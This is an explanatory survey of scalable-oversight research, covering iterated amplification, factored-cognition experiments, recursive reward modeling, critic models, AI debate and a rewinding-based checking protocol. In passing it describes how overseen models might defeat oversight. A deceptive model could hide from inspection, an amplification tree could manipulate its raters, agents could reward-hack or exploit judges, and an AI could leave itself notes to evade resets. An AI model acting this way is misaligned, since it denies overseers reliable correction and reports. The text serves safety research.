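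Iterated amplification, unlike AlphaZero, has no outside objective. The rules of Go determine who wins, so each finished game shows whether AlphaZero's moves worked, however strange they become. The standard for a good transit system is implicit in how the planner splits the question and weighs the answers. If she never thinks to ask about noise, nothing in training will reveal the omission.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this problem in March 2018, some months before the paper appeared. He was responding to Christiano's earlier writing on the idea, and MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines a Go-playing network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. One could train a second network to immediately produce the moves the first would reach after 100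 steps, run the second for longer, and repeat. But if the original network would stop improving at some point however long it ran, its successors will also stop improving, because they never learn from wins or losses. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

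With unlimited data and a perfect learner, X would end up imitating a huge tree of people who consult one another. Christiano calls this tree HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains that both the safety and the usefulness of the method depend on HCH. If some problems need an insight that no tree of people can reproduce, the method can't solve them. How well people can solve problems in small pieces is therefore very important, and researchers can test this without training any AI.

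### Can people work in small pieces?

Ought, a research nonprofit, ran the best-known experiments on this question. It used the term *factored cognition* for solving a complex problem through small tasks that people can do without knowing the whole problem.

The first experiment ran in the fall of 2018 and was based on an idea by Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 programmers took turns on math puzzles that one person could solve in 20 to 90 minutes. Each had ten minutes before passing their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. They spent 48 hours in total on 40 puzzles and solved four.

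The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. One player recalled that just reading the previous notes sometimes took the full ten minutes. Progress was easiest when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

These results aren't a fair test of factored cognition, though they look bad for it. The players were new to this way of working, and there were so many puzzles that most got little attention. A relay also differs from a tree, in which each person gets a separate question and never has to read a lot of notes.

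Ought tried splitting tasks into trees of subtasks, but any interesting task required an enormous number of subtasks, according to its *What we do and why* (2019). Ought therefore switched to splitting up the work of judging answers instead of producing them, partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide between two answers to a question about a music review but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to make a wrong answer look right. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each became a new task for another judge, who also had to decide which expert's answer was honest. Even these trees of questions became unwieldy. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision. Ought reported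 that it hadn't yet shown the method to work reliably.

Ought then ran a smaller experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

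| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

With the longer arguments, only one false claim passed, but more than half of the true claims failed. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, separately for each row. With other rules, accuracy on the longer arguments fell as low as 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the data can't show whether the longer arguments worked better than plain quotations.

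The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks scattered through the review made this clear, including one that a character had graduated from college, but no short quotation could show it. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a reviewer can make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without saying so in any one sentence.

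These results don't prove that real tasks can't be split, because the trees were at most two levels deep and Christiano's argument is about much larger ones that an AI makes practical. But Ought had hoped to show that deeper trees lead to better answers, and it found no clear evidence that they do.

### How errors add up

Even a perfect split of a task is of little use if errors accumulate as the answers are combined. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, all the steps in a 32-step tree, about the size needed for 63 moves, succeed 72% of the time. With 1,000 steps, they all succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

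Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system, in turn, was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers from X at once. With five levels, the losses in accuracy stayed small. Nobody knows how large they would be in a tree about transit systems, where a wrong estimate is also much harder to spot than a wrong chair.

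Voting can greatly reduce errors if the mistakes are random. With three independent attempts at each step and a majority vote, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.03%, and all 32 steps succeed 99% of the time. With nine attempts per step, the chance of any error in a million steps would be only about 1%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used language models to complete more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi without an error. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The system split the task into the smallest possible steps, took votes on each, and watched for signs of mistakes that several votes might share. The result refutes the simplest version of the objection, that long chains of imperfect steps must fail.

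However, the correct way to split the Towers of Hanoi is well known, and each step has one right answer. Votes also don't help when the voters make the same mistake, which is likely for copies of one model. If X underestimates construction costs because every published budget it has read was too optimistic, nine copies of X will too. X will then learn the low estimate as part of its answer to the larger question, and later rounds will rely on it.

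A person who checks the steps can also reject sound ones by mistake. Suppose each step of a sound argument independently has a 90% chance of passing the check. Under Ought's rule, one failed step is enough to reject the claim, so a sound argument with five steps would be accepted 59% of the time. Longer arguments therefore increase the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest expert, even though they provide more places to catch a liar.

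### Aligned parts and aligned wholes

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the tree as a whole could do something nobody in it would want, even if everyone in it were honest and well-meaning and made no mistakes.

Yudkowsky based this on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The replies are good Chinese, but the person understands none of it. Yudkowsky points out that this person also can't influence what the replies are about. In a large tree, people who each see one small piece may be in the same position. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a term that Christiano apparently found amusing but not unfair.

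In the transit example, the planner might ask one helper which land is cheapest to buy and another which route would face the fewest lawsuits. Both answer honestly. The resulting plan runs straight through the poorest part of the city, where land is cheap and few people can afford a lawyer. The planner may notice this, because she understands what a transit line does to a neighborhood. Yudkowsky worried about cases in which nobody in the tree would understand the plan well enough to notice.

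Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that takes a real grasp of calculus. He imagined helpers who knew only arithmetic in the morning, could learn algebra by the evening, and stopped working at the end of the day. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent the technique unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some smarter program. In that case, their good intentions would have no effect on what the program did.

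Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts isn't automatically aligned, but he argued that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, such as a search for whatever gets the most approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. Yudkowsky objected, among other things, that a large enough tree of these agents might contain such a search. The tree could then learn to manipulate its own members into approving of its plans, much as a trained model can learn to manipulate its raters. Christiano accepted that this would defeat the purpose. Amplification works only if splitting up the work can add ability without adding that kind of search. He saw their disagreement as being about how far thinking can be decomposed, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

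They also disagreed about how exact an imitation needs to be. Yudkowsky thought the most interesting feature of the proposal was that a perfect copy of a decent person would have that person's values, with nothing harmful added. Training an agent for results doesn't guarantee this. If the agent is rewarded for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, the program may also send hidden radio signals, which testing the solution would not reveal.

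Imitating a person can be harder than outperforming them. For example, playing Go so much like a historical master that scholars can't tell the difference takes more skill than beating him. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate a person perfectly would already be dangerously powerful, and that an imperfect imitation might lose the property that made imitation safe.

Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He wanted the amplified system, which is stronger than the agent it oversees, to inspect that agent's internal workings for harmful side effects. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which an agent would behave worst. He considered both problems hard and wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

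Hubinger describes a version in which the amplified system inspects X every time the training target changes, so the overseer is always at least as strong as anything X has been trained to imitate. A deceptive X might still hide if the tools for inspecting it aren't good enough.

On balance, Yudkowsky showed that the alignment of the whole system needs a separate argument. Christiano's reply gives conditions under which the system might be aligned, but no evidence that it is. The 2018 experiments don't bear on this dispute, because a program that halves numbers has no values to preserve. Yudkowsky thought a millionfold slowdown would make the method useless, and Christiano agreed, adding that even a tenfold one almost certainly would. By that standard, the doubled computation in the 2018 experiments is encouraging, although those tasks needed none of the inspection that Christiano was relying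 on.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

Christiano and colleagues left a convincing demonstration on a real task to future work. Ought moved on to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI assistant that finds and summarizes research papers. Parts of the idea have become common, usually without a person to split the question. Teams of AI agents now divide programming work under a manager that is also a model. When language models train on mathematics problems that a program can check, the process is closer to AlphaZero, because the check supplies an outside objective. DeepSeek has a model reason through a rubric before it scores its own answers. This is nearer to amplification because the extra reasoning creates the training signal, though no person splits the question there either.

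Two studies from 2026 tested splitting questions into parts with people and current models, though neither trained a model on the results. In both, the model split the question and people helped with the parts, reversing the roles in iterated amplification. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure of its answer. The model divided each question into subtasks, answered them, and passed those with a confidence below 0.8 to a person. It then combined the results into a final answer.

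Compared with people working alone, this raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that require searching for facts, 25 on questions about long texts, and 18 on difficult academic questions. These figures are rough because each comes from about 30 questions or fewer. Accuracy did not improve on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think the model split up the content of the conversation and dropped the question of whether the speaker was hiding something. Many of the tasks for which people want better oversight are like these deception tests.

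The second study tried to fix the problem by having the model explain how each subtask related to the overall question. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, most of them related to AI safety, and took the most common answer of three people for each. With subtasks prepared by Google's Gemini, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But the gain came entirely from questions that Gemini answered correctly by itself. On the questions it got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. (The study's records don't establish that people ended up in the two conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.)

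The people were mostly reviewing the model's work. On one set of factual questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks before anyone saw them. Shi and colleagues still list iterated amplification among the current proposals for overseeing AI, and call it an open question which tasks can usefully be split. Their results also point to a problem that could not have appeared with a hard-coded decomposer. If $H$ tends to accept whatever X suggests, $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ gives much the same answers as X, and X has little new to learn from it.

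## Can trained agents help people evaluate other agents?

In iterated amplification, copies of an agent help a person work out an answer, which the agent then learns to give by itself. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which agents instead help a person evaluate another agent. Agents that have already learned simpler tasks through reward modeling provide reports, which the person uses to give feedback to a more capable agent.

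### Judging a fantasy novel

Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To compare two drafts, a person would have to read both, which could take days, and training might need thousands of comparisons. The developers therefore train helper agents first:

- One summarizes the plot.
- One checks spelling and grammar.
- One describes how the characters develop.
- One assesses how well the prose flows.

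The summarizer, for example, learns from people's choices between two summaries of the same plot. Leike and colleagues point out that most educated people could do these jobs themselves, though few could write a good novel.

The novelist agent trains next. It writes two drafts, and a person uses the helpers' reports on both to pick the better one. These choices train the novelist's reward model. The person still makes the decision, so they can ignore a report that looks wrong or check it against the draft.

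The chain of helpers can be longer. A plot summary is hard to judge without reading the novel, so an even simpler helper could look up the passages each sentence of the summary is based on. In general, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps a person judge agent $A_k$, and its job has to be simpler and narrower than $A_k$'s. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager only evaluates the people directly below. As the chain grows, the person does a smaller share of the judging and has to trust the helpers with more of the details.

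The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks for plagiarism, the novelist can copy other books without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" describes recursive reward modeling as iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of imitation. An agent that imitates the answers of a person and their helper agents can't learn to give better answers than that team. With reward modeling, an agent that writes novels only has to write something that the person and the helpers recognize as good, which may be better than anything they could write. But it will also learn to write whatever gets good reports from the helpers, so reward hacking is a risk again.

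### Alignment by induction

Leike and colleagues suggest an argument for alignment that is similar to mathematical induction. Induction proves a statement about all positive whole numbers by showing that it holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. People can judge $A_1$ without help, so they can align it. If $A_{k-1}$ is aligned, its help lets people judge $A_k$ well enough to align that too. Every agent in the chain is then aligned.

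The argument works only if errors stay bounded, because an agent can be slightly misaligned, whereas a statement about numbers is either true or false. Let $e_k$ be the share of judgments about $A_k$ that people get wrong. Suppose each level adds new errors $\varepsilon$ and also passes on the previous level's errors, multiplied by some factor $c$:

$$e_k = \varepsilon + c\,e_{k-1}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $c$ is 0.5, the error rate stays below 2% at every level. At the eighth level, it reaches 8% if $c$ is 1 and 49% if $c$ is 1.5, which is about as bad as guessing at random.

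Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether errors accumulate. They suggest using several agents for the same job, or training agents to look for mistakes, which would lower $c$.

### What complexity theory does and doesn't support

Leike and colleagues also compare the method to a hierarchy of problems in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip. Logicians write this kind of problem as $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$, meaning that some $x$ passes the check $\varphi$. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes $x$ and the person checks it.

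A helper lets people tackle problems of the form $\exists x\,\forall y.\,\varphi(x,y)$, where $x$ has to pass the check for every possible $y$. Suppose $x$ is the design of a bridge with room for 40 trucks, and $y$ is a load, meaning the set of places that are occupied. There are $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, possible loads. An engineer can calculate whether the bridge holds under one of them but can't go through them all. A helper can search for the load most likely to break the bridge, so the engineer only has to check that one.

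*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes this step in terms of criticism. The question is whether there is an answer to which nobody can find a valid objection, and the person only has to recognize a valid objection when a helper presents one. Another level of helpers, which criticize the objections, adds another quantifier ($\exists$ or $\forall$) to the question. Basically every formal statement mathematicians care about can be written with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, so Leike and colleagues suggest that recursive reward modeling could cover a very general range of tasks.

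The analogy describes what ideal agents and an ideal judge could achieve, but it doesn't show that training produces such agents. If the helper misses the one load that breaks the bridge, the person will approve a bad design. The analogy also assumes that someone can write down $\varphi$, which nobody can do for a novel, and that the person always applies it correctly. An agent that searches through many designs will tend to find the ones that the person misjudges.

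Complexity theory does not prove that judging is easier than doing. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would apply only to the hardest cases of those problems. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-discovered results against a stronger belief, the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that solving certain NP problems takes exponentially long. Even if the hypothesis is false, those problems could still be much harder to solve than to check, though by less than researchers had thought.

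Some tasks may not break down into easier judgments. Saunders and colleagues give the example of deciding how to solve climate change. To judge a proposal, a person may need answers to complex economic questions, and those may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

### Summarizing whole books

In the largest early test, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarize books averaging more than 100,000 words, although the model could read only about 1,500 words at a time (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021).

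A program split each book into sections, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined groups of these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarized each group. This continued until one summary remained. If each round shortens the text by a factor of ten, a book of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. The model's input also included summaries of earlier parts of the book for context.

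Wu and colleagues trained the model with the standard RLHF pipeline. People judged a summary near the top of the tree by comparing it only with the shorter summaries directly below it. The model thus helped its judges by providing these lower-level summaries. Without them, people would have had to read the whole book for each judgment, which Wu and colleagues estimate would have cost over 50 times as much.

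The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. The best model got 6 out of 7 for over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for over 15%. On average, however, people's summaries were much better than the model's, which often read like lists of events.

Mistakes from every level accumulated in the final text, so summaries of whole books got clearly lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Training on the full tree was also no better than training on just the first group of sections and the summary that combined them, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect that errors from the lower levels made the higher levels hard to train. Each round of training also changed the summaries that the higher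 levels took as input.

When people and models judge parts of a text separately, they can miss context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model was given only one section and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A judge who saw only the same section could easily approve this, and a judge higher up the tree would see only the mistaken summary. Themes can also disappear, because if resentment builds up through dozens of small remarks, each may be too minor to appear in a summary of its chapter. Ought's judges had the same trouble with film reviews.

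Today's leading models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree to summarize one. But people still need a shortcut to judge the summary, because reading the novel takes them as long as it did in 2021.

### Critics that point out flaws

A trained agent can help people evaluate another agent's work by criticizing it instead of summarizing it. Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to criticize short summaries that answered a question about a text. They asked people to find as many flaws in such summaries as they could, alone or with eight criticisms from the model.

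With the model's help, people found about 50% more flaws, most of them minor. For some texts, the researchers had asked a person to write a deliberately misleading answer and record the planted flaw. Other people found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. False alarms were about as common either way. The writers of the misleading answers considered 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't.

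This doesn't yet show that people judged better overall. The team had first tested whether criticism helped people choose the better of two answers, which is what reward modeling needs. Criticism written by people led to a statistically significant improvement, while the model's criticism led to a small improvement within the margin of error. One possible reason is that most answers have minor flaws, so listing more of them for both answers doesn't show which is better.

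Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can detect flaws they don't describe. They picked the better of two answers using either the model's estimate of whether each contained a flaw or people's ratings of how serious the flaws it described were. On the summaries, the model's estimate worked better, and the gap remained in larger models. On some simpler tasks, such as addition, the descriptions worked better, possibly because people checked them and filtered out false ones. A gap between what models detect and what they describe would be a serious problem for recursive reward modeling, because the person can use only what the helpers tell them.

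OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a stronger critic for computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The programmers then rated several criticisms of the same code, including their own, and the researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT through RLHF. The programmers could judge the criticisms more easily because they knew of at least one real bug in the code.

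CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. A critic that lists more possible bugs will find more real ones but also report more false ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

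McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and may have swayed the reviewers. Even so, CriticGPT found real mistakes in data that OpenAI was using.

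The team didn't test whether a model trained on the improved judgments would write better code, because that would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic can remove some human biases while introducing consistent biases of its own, which don't average out.

### Judging the critics

If people need help to judge an answer, they may also need help to judge a critique of it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each additional level of critique makes judging easier. Some people answered exam questions. Others compared two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group did the same with two critiques.

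Each level also uses more people's work, so some improvement is to be expected anyway. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the levels with majority votes that took about the same total effort as one critique of critiques. The table gives the share of correct answers on 64 high-school mathematics questions:

| | One person's answer | Majority vote with equal total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 66% | 82% |
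| After comparing two answers | 83% | 87% |
| After comparing two critiques | 91% | 91% |

Voting could have accounted for most of the gain over a single person, but the critiques added another 9 percentage points. Another level of critique raised accuracy to 94%. On an English test, however, a vote among people who had compared answers did as well as a critique of critiques, with both reaching 61%.

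The extra levels of critique helped less when an AI had written the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people got 44% right alone and 69% after comparing two answers by the language model Qwen2.5-72B. Adding the model's critiques raised this to 70%, and a further level of critique lowered it to 66%. These last two changes amount to one and three questions, since each question is worth 1.6 percentage points. The model got 63% right by itself, so most of the benefit came from seeing answers by a model that was better at these questions than the people were.

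### Helpers that argue with each other

A critic can be wrong, so the person may want to hear a reply. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. In theory, debate could let a judge who can only do quick checks settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. But Guan and colleagues stress that this result assumes one debater is truthful.

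An honest debater who knows that a conclusion is false can still lose by failing to find the error in the argument for it. For example, a false proof might have a thousand plausible steps, only one of which is wrong, and a judge who sees no specific error may side with the liar. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol in which one debater splits the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to locate the error. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

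Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but often didn't help when everyone had the same information. In recent training experiments, debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary feedback from an AI judge, though debaters have also learned to exploit the judge.

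Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Accuracy started low partly because the study deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%.

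AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of identical AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

### When help makes people more certain

Most debate experiments assign the AI a side, so the judge can't simply trust it. In real use, a judge often knows the model's own answer and that the model is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how well people find mistakes in this situation. They used difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always.

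In their first study, 192 people answered questions before and after chatting with an older OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all the model's answers. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. This didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

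The second study gave 106 freelancers much more time. For each of 48 questions, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Both groups were about as accurate as GPT-4, at 73% with the list and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of the items on the lists were likely to be useful. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also got 73%, and two of them were more accurate than any of the 106 others.

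Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what you already think. A wrong answer usually contains several true claims, and each one that people verify can make the conclusion seem more likely. The effect persisted in a group that earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer.

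A person can exceed 74% accuracy without catching any mistakes, by accepting every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time. Feedback from such a person can't correct the model. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether people who receive a form of help are more accurate than they would be if they always trusted the model, and how they do on the questions that the model gets wrong.

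They also reexamined a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the chatbot otherwise. That strategy stops helping once the chatbot knows everything the person does.

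### Learning more than the judge knows

In *weak-to-strong generalization*, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, without using helpers to improve them, and test whether it outperforms its teacher. This can work if the strong model already has the right concept, because the labels then only have to identify it and the model doesn't have to copy every mistake. But the strong model can still learn a mistake that the teacher makes consistently. The two approaches can be combined, since a model that generalizes well still benefits from better labels.

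### Checking an agent without an honest helper

Debate needs a truthful debater, but two copies of a dishonest model might both lie. Guan and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need a truthful debater. It relies on developers being able to save an AI's state and later restore it, leaving the AI with no memory of what happened in between.

One of their examples is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company broke. Reaching that decision might take thousands of small judgments about individual passages, far more than a lawyer could make. The method has three main steps:

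1. The AI settles on an answer to every small judgment and on a detailed record of how those answers lead to its conclusion.
2. A program checks small, randomly chosen parts of this record. Before each question, it returns the AI to the moment when it had just settled on its answers.
3. The lawyer makes a few randomly chosen judgments independently and compares them with the AI's.

Resetting the AI to its earlier state prevents it from adjusting its story to fit questions it has already heard. This fails if the AI can leave itself notes somewhere the program doesn't reset.

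The lawyer needs to make only a few judgments because the method is limited to *robust* conclusions, which stay the same even if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the small judgments change. If the AI's conclusion is wrong but follows from its answers, more than that fraction of its answers must be wrong. The chance that $t$ random checks all miss the wrong answers is then less than $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 44 checks are enough to catch a false conclusion 99% of the time, regardless of the total number of judgments.

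Guan and colleagues tried this on a program that recognizes handwritten digits by taking a majority vote among up to 67 million small judgments. The checker typically needed to look up only about 80 of them. The AI's side of the protocol took about 60 times as long as running the program directly. Guan and colleagues say the experiment is only a proof of concept. They had selected images with robust results, and anyone can estimate a majority from a random sample without an AI's help. The full method is for calculations in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

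Restricting the method to robust conclusions excludes some of the cases that matter most. If a single memo among 10,000 documents proves that the company broke the law, changing one judgment changes the conclusion, and 44 random checks have less than a 1 in 200 chance of finding the memo. The method also treats the lawyer's judgments as correct, so it can't catch an error that the lawyer would make too.
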